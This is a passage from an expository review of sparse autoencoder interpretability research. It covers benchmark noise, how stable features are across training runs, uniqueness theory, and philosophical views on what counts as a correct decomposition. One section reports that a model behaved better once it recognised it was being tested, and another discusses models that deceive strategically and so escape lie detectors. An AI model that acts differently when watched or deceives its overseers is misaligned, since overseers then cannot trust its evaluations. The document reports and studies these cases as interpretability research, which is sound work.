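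### How large does a difference have to be?

Chanin measured the noise in each score by evaluating one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The seed affects such things as which latents the explainer describes. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two SAEs that is reliable at the 95% level is

2.78 × s × √2 ≈ 3.93 s

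The factor √2 is there because both SAEs' scores are noisy. The factor 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. The table shows the results when each SAE is evaluated once.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| SAEBench sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
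| SAEBench sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

TPP with 50 latents is almost useless for a single comparison, because one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for the difference to be meaningful. The sae-probes version of sparse probing is much less noisy than SAEBench's original because it averages over 113 datasets instead of five.

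The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 that separates trained from frozen SAEs on one-latent sparse probing is below the 0.035 threshold, so a single evaluation of each SAE could not reliably detect it. Some of their apparent equality may therefore come from a noisy test.

However, a score with low noise may still not mean much. RAVEL's disentanglement score is among the most repeatable in the table, but it is also the one on which soft-frozen SAEs matched ordinary ones.

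### Scores that fall during training

A good score should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 27 points during training. Most scores rose, including both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement. TPP rose with ten or fewer latents switched off but fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more switched off. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting. Someone who relied on TPP or SCR could therefore conclude that a half-trained SAE was better than a finished one.

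Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which did well on SAEBench partly because of such tests. Shi and colleagues note that Matryoshka SAEs still do well on other measurements, including RAVEL disentanglement and the absorption score, which the audit did not cover.

### Ranking similar SAEs

Chanin also checked whether different scores ranked the same SAEs in the same order. For the four SAEs just described, which differ in both design and sparsity, the average rank correlation between pairs of scores was +0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one training setting, it was +0.08, so the ranking on one score gave almost no information about the ranking on another. The one-latent and ten-latent versions of the same sparse probing test had a correlation of −0.4. Correlations between rankings of four items are crude, but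 averaging them over many pairs of scores makes the difference between the two groups of SAEs more convincing.

Most papers on SAE design compare similar SAEs, such as two versions of one architecture. If the scores rank such SAEs almost independently of one another, an author who tries enough scores will usually find one that ranks the new version higher.

To find out which scores could separate the Matryoshka variants, Chanin trained each of the four from three different random seeds and evaluated all twelve SAEs at several points in training. The variation in each score has three sources: the variant, the training seed and the point in training. The quantity of interest is the variant's share:

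share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_point)

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 0.20 as the threshold for a reliable signal. Only 7 of 34 scores exceeded it. Four were basic measurements of the SAE: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed vectors, and the share of latents that are alive. The others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement.

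The most precise scores thus mainly measure reconstruction, which was a poor guide in the synthetic experiments to whether an SAE had recovered the true features. On the other 27 scores, the best variant was little more consistent across the three training seeds than if it had been chosen at random. Nine of these scores had a different best variant for each seed, and random choice would produce about ten such cases.

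Flaws in the scores may not be the whole explanation, because the four variants could be equally good at everything except reconstruction. Either way, someone who trains each variant once and keeps the highest-scoring one is mostly choosing between random seeds.

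## Would another training run find the same features?

Retraining an SAE on the same activation vectors with the same settings but a different random seed can change both its scores and its latents. The latents may differ even when the two SAEs reconstruct the vectors equally well. If one true set of features exists and training reliably finds it, repeated runs should agree, so disagreement is a problem for anyone who hopes that an SAE lists the features a network really uses. It also means that researchers who have described thousands of latents in one SAE must start again with the next.

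However, agreement does not show that the features are true. Principal components are the same every time they are computed on the same data, apart from their signs, whether or not the network uses them. Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They think this helped an earlier study find matching latents in neighbouring layers.

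### When is a sparse description unique?

In the plane with directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 6) has two descriptions that are equally sparse:

(3, 6) = 3·d1 + 6·d2 = 2·d2 + 5·d3

Whether this can happen depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Directions are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with at least one nonzero weight, is zero.

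To see why the spark matters, let D be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and let f and g be two codes (lists of activations) for the same vector. Then Df = Dg, so D(f − g) = 0. If each code has at most k active elements, f − g has at most 2k nonzero entries. Unless f and g are identical, some set of at most 2k directions must therefore be dependent. This is impossible if

2k < spark(D)

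so under this condition no vector has two different codes with k or fewer active elements.

No two of d1, d2 and d3 are parallel, so any two are independent. All three together are dependent, because 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2 − d3 = 0. The spark is therefore 3, and only codes with one active element are guaranteed to be unique. For example, 5·d3 is the only way to write (3, 4) with one active element, but the condition does not guarantee a unique code for (3, 6), which needs two.

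In a space with d dimensions, any d + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Random directions almost always reach this maximum. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that would make every code with up to 1,152 active latents unique, far more than most SAEs use. But a few latents can lower the spark of the whole dictionary. Three in one plane reduce it to 3, and two with the same direction reduce it to 2. If two directions are almost parallel, the code may be unique in theory, but a tiny error in the vector can change it greatly.

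### When is the dictionary itself unique?

The spark condition assumes a known dictionary, but an SAE also has to find the directions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that data can determine both the directions and their coefficients in each vector. Suppose every vector combines at most k of m true directions, and those directions satisfy the spark condition. Given enough varied data, any other dictionary of m directions that reproduces every vector exactly, using at most k directions for each, must contain the true directions, though their order and scale can differ.

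The proof is easy when k is 1. Each vector is then a multiple of one true direction, and we need only m vectors, one along each direction. Any other dictionary must also describe each vector with one direction, so it needs a direction parallel to each of the m true ones. Since it has only m directions, it cannot contain any others.

For larger k, the proof needs data from every possible combination of k directions. In one version, k + 1 random vectors from each combination are enough, which makes the total

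(k + 1) × (number of ways to choose k directions from m)

With 16,384 directions and k = 20, this is about 10⁶⁷ vectors, whereas SAEs train on billions at most. Fewer might be enough, because the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. But many combinations of concepts never occur in any text, so no amount of real data can meet the theorem's condition.

Real activations may not meet the other conditions either. SAEs don't reconstruct them exactly, nobody knows the true number of features, and the activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. Training may also stop short of the best available dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that TopK SAEs are well placed to meet the conditions, since they fix the number of active latents and training reduces their reconstruction error.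 Some error remains, though, so the theorem gives a reason to expect better agreement between runs of these SAEs but doesn't guarantee it.

Even where such a theorem applies, the dictionary is unique only for a given limit on the number of active elements. Suppose every vector lies along either d1 or d2. If the limit is one active element, no other pair of directions can reproduce all the vectors. If the limit is two, d3 and d4 = (−0.8, 0.6) also reproduce them exactly. The theorem gives no basis for choosing the limit or for treating the sparsest description as the right one.

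### How many latents reappear?

Comparing two runs requires pairing their latents first, since an SAE stores them in an arbitrary order. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

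Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

Many of these unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to short fragments inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some features that people would recognise as meaningful. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a full list of the features a model uses.

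Song and colleagues replied that runs can agree much better than this. They measured consistency as the average similarity of the paired decoder directions:

consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions of the i-th pair and n is the number of pairs. TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This does not contradict the figure of 42%, because an average is different from a share above a threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, consistency would be 0.80 but only half the latents would count as shared.

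The SAEs were different too. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with half as many latents on the residual stream and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Paulo and Belrose had already found that narrower SAEs agree more. The reply therefore shows that 30% is not a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that a typical SAE reaches 0.80.

Average similarity also differs greatly between common and rare latents. In the TopK SAEs, it was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. Someone auditing a model for an unusual problem may need the rare latents, which are the least likely to reappear in another run.

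Training runs can disagree even when there are true features to find. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data that had 80 true features. The best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but consistency between runs was only 0.77. Each run could represent the true features well and still use its spare latents differently.

### Why some latents don't come back

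When a latent appears in one training run but not in another, comparing those two runs can't show whether it is rare or was missing from the second by chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. They classed 52% of latents as stable (found in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% as unstable (found in at most 5%).

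The unstable latents fired less often. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency. Their descriptions were more likely to concern spelling or punctuation, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

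Although the individual directions changed from run to run, the unstable latents tended to occupy the same part of the activation space. One run might learn d1 and d2, while another learns d3 and d4 in the same plane. To test whether this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues created synthetic data in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. We would expect this from the spark condition, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

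The explanation is less certain for GPT-2, where the unstable latents covered the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That is still far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore present their synthetic result as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains every unstable latent.

The design of the SAE also affected stability. The table compares three designs with similar L0.

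| SAE design | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

The design with the worst reconstruction was by far the most stable, so an SAE chosen by either measure alone could do badly on the other. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues, who tuned each design for consistency, found the opposite. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly between runs. The ranking of designs therefore seems to depend on the training settings.

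Unlike automated interpretability scores, stability clearly separates trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply. A latent's reappearance across training runs is therefore better evidence than its interpretability score that it reflects something the model learned, though it is not evidence that the model computes with that latent.

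### Can better training make runs agree?

More training data helps SAEs learn consistent features, but reconstruction is a poor guide to how much is needed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on only 5 million tokens recovered nearly as much of the model's loss as the reference, but just 2% of its latents closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. If training stops when reconstruction levels off, the latents will be far from settled.

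More data may not be enough to make training runs find the same features. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but only if training finds the best dictionary and no other dictionary is equally good.

The encoder may be another source of disagreement. It has to choose the active latents in a single step, and its mistakes affect how the decoder's directions change during training. In a test on synthetic data in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), one ReLU SAE learned almost perfect directions, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping those directions and solving a separate optimisation problem for each vector raised the correlation to 0.98.

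They then used this slower procedure throughout training and called the method Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). For each vector, it searches for the best sparse code given the current dictionary before updating the dictionary. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including several where ordinary SAEs failed. On two small language models and two image models, feature directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, and activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These were 2% and 13% higher than the best existing design on each measure.

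The result suggests that some disagreement comes from how SAEs are usually trained, not from the activations. But more consistent latents were not generally better detectors. In sparse probing of the two language models, ConSDL performed about as well as ordinary SAEs, and sometimes slightly worse.

The same study shows that duplicate latents can inflate a consistency score. ConSDL penalises latents that fire together and have very similar directions. A version without this penalty had higher consistency on one image model (0.85 versus 0.78), but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. Copies make it easier to find a good match in another run, so researchers should count duplicates whenever they report consistency.

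### Feature splitting and wider dictionaries

Training runs with the same seed and data can still find different features if they use different numbers of latents. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text. A larger one showed feature splitting, with separate latents for the letters, the digits, and stretches that encoded readable text.

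If larger SAEs only split the latents of smaller ones, a small SAE would be a coarse but complete version of a large one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with SAE stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new latent had to replace old ones to avoid counting it twice.

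They found both kinds. A GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure" with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete.

Larger SAEs had a different fault in that some of their latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. It used 2,304 meta-latents to describe 49,152 latents, with about four active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

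A language model that saw only the descriptions of the active meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are neither complete nor atomic ("atomic" means indivisible into smaller meaningful parts). Their evidence against atomicity is weaker than their evidence against completeness, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Also, a direction that people can divide into familiar concepts could still function as a single unit in the network. The study covered only two models and no very large SAEs, and it leaves open whether another method could find a complete set of atomic units.

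### The atomic-features theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector combines at most K of M fixed directions, which they call atoms. They also strengthen the spark condition to exclude combinations of directions that almost cancel. Under these assumptions, they prove that every exact dictionary needs at least K active elements for at least one vector, and that an exact dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K for at least one vector.

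The proof also requires the strengths of the atoms to vary independently. This excludes the simplest version of the blue-square example, in which each concept is either on or off. Every blue square then has the same vector, so a single "blue square" latent can replace two latents. But if strengths vary, one blue square might be 2·blue + 1·square and another 1·blue + 2·square. These vectors point in different directions, so no single latent can reproduce both. How much real activations vary in this way has to be measured.

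A second theorem explains how different SAEs could disagree even if atoms exist. A dictionary with too few latents should recover the most common atoms first. Let pᵢ be how often atom i is active, and let T(m) be the total frequency of all atoms after the m most common. An SAE with m latents that has the right sparsity and comes close to the best possible loss will recover every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

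where C is a constant that does not depend on m. Wider SAEs leave out less, so T(m) falls and more atoms pass the test. On this view, small and large SAEs differ because they have found different amounts of the same list.

Peng and colleagues studied SAEs for two embedding models, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They predicted that many latents in a small SAE would persist in all larger ones, and about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. They also predicted that SAEs trained on different data would share latents. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

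The third prediction contradicts the usual account of feature splitting. A broad latent may disappear as an SAE grows, but it should return once the SAE has room for both the broad feature and the narrow ones. The table shows this for a latent that represents the prefix "a". The last four columns give the share of examples on which the latent fires for each two-letter prefix.

| Latents | Active per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
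|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general latent for "a". The largest SAE had both the prefix latents and the general one, but it was allowed four times as many active latents per text. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same allowance, the general latent no longer disappeared. Excessive sparsity may therefore cause much of the splitting that researchers had attributed to width.

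These results count against the idea that larger SAEs only divide features more and more finely, but they are weaker evidence for atoms. The theorem guarantees far fewer matches than the experiments found. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the SAE's width. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate components that explain similar amounts of variance. An embedding model's output summarises a whole text, so the predictions still need testing on the activations inside a language model.

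Research on image models gives another reason for caution. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined whether general latents are active whenever more specific ones are, as a latent for tennis should be whenever one for tennis rackets is. They found that absorption systematically damaged these hierarchies. This included a milder form of absorption, in which the specific latent weakens the general one without turning it off. If the atomic theory is right, the damage should shrink in SAEs with enough latents and a high enough limit on how many can be active.

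## Can one decomposition be correct apart from any use?

Even if every training run found the same dictionary, people could still disagree about whether it was the correct one. Their disagreement would mix three claims: that some ways of dividing up a network are wrong, that exactly one is right, and that one is best. The first can be true without the other two, as factoring 12 shows. Writing 12 as 3 × 5 is wrong, but 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 are both right, and which is better for seating twelve guests depends on whether the tables hold four people or six. Only 2 × 2 × 3 consists entirely of primes, but the other two are still correct and more useful for seating the guests.

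Researchers who look for a network's true features hope to find a single correct decomposition, much like a number's prime factorization. Others doubt that such a decomposition exists, or that it would matter much if it did.

### The case for joints

Realists hold that a trained network has a structure of its own, which a description can get right or wrong. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". They argue that the obvious parts are not the right divisions, because neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic and some representations seem to spread across several layers.

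The best argument for realism is that a network's computation treats some directions differently from others. In the earlier example of a network that computes x², the next layer adds three neurons with weights 1, 2 and 2. Moving the activations along (2, −1, 0) leaves the sum unchanged, because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, while moving them along (1, 2, 2) changes it. This is true whatever anyone wants to do with the network, so describing (2, −1, 0) as a direction that the next layer uses would be a mistake.

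Sharkey and colleagues give a real example, a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. People might do this task by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone looking only for the steps a person would take would have missed it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this idea into a general theory. They argue that a network that generalises to new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's at each layer. Matching outputs is not enough, since a person can get 42 from 17 + 25 either by carrying or by counting on their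 fingers.

These arguments strongly support the claim that some decompositions are wrong, but give less support to the claim that exactly one is right. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the working assumptions of many interpretability researchers: activations encode the variables of a computation, layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can understand at some level. These assumptions could all hold for a network that has several good descriptions. In the x² example, "three neurons with weights 1, 2 and 2" and "one unit that holds x²" both correctly describe the computation on the four whole-number inputs.

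Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that no current method has found a network's natural divisions. When researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. An SAE's latents also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on chats have good latents for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general text usually lack.

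A realist can reply that these faults lie in the method and don't rule out a correct decomposition. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

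Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler logical steps. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only input A is 1 and whether only input B is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. Both always give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so a full explanation has to specify the algorithm and which neurons carry out each step. Méloux and colleagues called two explanations incompatible if they explained the same behaviour under the same rules but specified different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

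They searched for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps. There were about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

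One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes whether at least one input is 1 if we count any value of 1 or more as "yes", and whether both are 1 if we count only 2 as "yes".

Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the search from algorithms, and none did in the search from circuits. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four tasks brought no clear further reduction. This offers some hope for language models, which must use the same neurons for many tasks. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten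 zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

This is stronger evidence against the tests than against realism. The circuit test only requires that part of a network can compute XOR by itself, so it may accept parts that the whole network barely uses. Two circuits can also both be sufficient, in which case they conflict only if someone calls one of them *the* circuit. Claims of that kind may be common. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. (Some of this may be loose wording, since they judged the strength of a claim by verbs such as "encodes".)

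Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify anything it left out. Such tests might eliminate most of the 45,702 candidates, but the study doesn't show that they would leave only one.

A test can accept thousands of explanations and still reject many others. The study's tests rejected every circuit that got XOR wrong, and in some networks the researchers found no valid explanation.

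### Levels of mechanism

Pluralists don't expect better tests to identify one correct decomposition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise "the assumption of the One True Decomposition". They compare networks with living systems, which biologists study at the level of ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a single event, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, and the smaller parts are no more real than the larger ones. Which level matters most depends on the researcher's goal.

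If networks are like this, some apparent failures of SAEs may not be failures. When a wider dictionary splits one latent into several, Williams and colleagues would ask what each version helps people understand, predict or change, rather than which version is correct, as researchers often do.

The comparison with biology works better for some disagreements than for others. Cells are made of molecules, so the two descriptions are compatible, and a general latent for base64 text can be compatible with narrower ones in the same way. But when two SAEs of the same width learn different latents, those latents are not descriptions at different levels. Neither are the rival explanations of XOR, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the goal and the kind of simplification the same. A pluralist can point to similar cases in physics, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical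 mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention. These describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. In those cases, though, a difference in purpose doesn't explain why there are two accounts.

Even if more than one decomposition can be correct, others can be wrong. Williams and colleagues want decompositions to support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a decomposition can fail at all three. Joshi and colleagues recount an example involving BERT, an early language model. A linear probe could read a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but when researchers removed the information that such probes relied on, BERT's predictions hardly changed. A description in which BERT's predictions depended on that information would therefore have been wrong at any level.

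Whether a decomposition is wrong therefore depends on what someone claims for it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim about features:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Representation | The activations carry information about the feature |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind can recover the feature accurately |
| Identification | The method has recovered the feature's own direction |
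| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activations |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of new interventions |

The probe on BERT supports the first two claims about parts of speech, but not the claim that BERT's predictions depend on them. Only identification requires the method to find particular directions. Two dictionaries with different directions could both pass the functional substitution test, and both could fail the mechanistic faithfulness test.

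### Judging by results

Pragmatists care less about whether a decomposition is true than about what it helps people do. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this approach in December 2025. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge progress by results on those tasks rather than by internal measures such as reconstruction error.

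The proposal came partly from experience. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and reduced their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but found it hard to say what this achieved. Although an error of zero would have been very useful, nobody knew how much a smaller error helped, or how small it had to be for any particular purpose.

The team's main example of the alternative comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers found a serious flaw in the tests without a complete list of the model's features, and SAEs did no better than the simple steering direction.

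Yet the example also shows why truth can matter to a pragmatist. The direction might have included something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests. Subtracting it would then have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues think this unlikely, but their interpretation of the 8% figure is correct only if they are right about what the direction represents.

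Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy task is informative only if the method has found structure that matters beyond that task. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and they interpret the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar text in the same way. Several representations could have done well on the training data, and nothing in that data determined which would work on other inputs. They want researchers to state what evidence would rule out the alternatives, so that people can predict such failures before relying on a method.

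A pragmatist can accept most of this and respond by testing methods on more varied data. The objection shows that a decomposition can succeed on one task for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. It doesn't show that only one decomposition would succeed everywhere, and Joshi and colleagues don't claim that. They compare different sets of units to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry, and hold that evidence can establish the relations that all adequate descriptions share.

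They also think the amount of agreement needed depends on the task. In the earlier example of French legal language, a linear classifier works equally well with either dictionary, but only one lets someone remove the French by changing a single unit. Evidence that can't distinguish the two dictionaries is therefore enough for the classifier but not for the edit.

The differences researchers can detect also depend on how they can intervene on a model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two dictionaries may seem equivalent until someone tries a new kind of intervention. The structure could exist before anyone has a use for it, but a new use may lead someone to look for it.

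People may also improve the score on a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. They recommend checking proxies regularly and replacing those that no longer track the goal, which is difficult when the goal concerns future models that nobody can test yet. But measures that aren't tied to a use can mislead in the same way, as reconstruction did in the synthetic experiments.

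### Can general standards pick the best explanation?

If several explanations pass the same tests, scientists usually prefer the one that is simpler or explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to make this judgement systematic in *Evaluating Explanations*. They begin with a real dispute between two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave conflicting accounts of the same model.

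Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework collects "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science. A good explanation should fit the existing data, predict new data, rule out many possible observations, connect separate facts, contain no contradictions, be simple, and appeal to general laws where it can. They regard these virtues as signs that an explanation is true, not just convenient. If they are right, the virtues could rank explanations before anyone has chosen a use.

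One of the virtues they consider most important is being hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust the explanation to fit whatever happens. They score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score. Suppose we measure both terms in bits. Adding a latent that improves the fit by 6 bits but takes 10 bits to describe lowers the score by 4, so the addition isn't worthwhile. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that SAEs often do badly by this standard. Some latents help to reconstruct activations but have little effect on the model's output, and researchers often add more latents without a clear justification.

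The virtues can conflict, most obviously when a more accurate explanation is also more complicated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend aiming for the best available trade-off. The formula above treats a bit of accuracy and a bit of complexity as equal, whatever the use, but it must still be applied to some set of data. As with description length, whether extra detail is worth the added bits depends on how much text there is to explain. It could also depend on whether that text is legal documents or computer code. Someone has to decide how much of the model's behaviour the explanation should cover, and that decision usually depends on what they want the explanation for.

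Other virtues require similar choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These can rank explanations differently, just as L0 and description length can rank dictionaries differently. Their idea of fruitfulness, success on new data, includes usefulness on practical tasks, so it can depend directly on which tasks people choose. In the XOR case, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation either, and they question whether one extra neuron would be a good reason to reject a completely different account.

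Even without a fixed use, general standards still rule out an explanation that contradicts itself, or one that is less accurate and more complicated than a rival and no better in any other respect. But they aren't always enough to choose between a rough explanation and a detailed one when both are good.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this even in their other paper, which defends the ur-explanation. They say the ideal explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with it. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They are realists about what explanations should match, but they also think the best explanation depends on its use.

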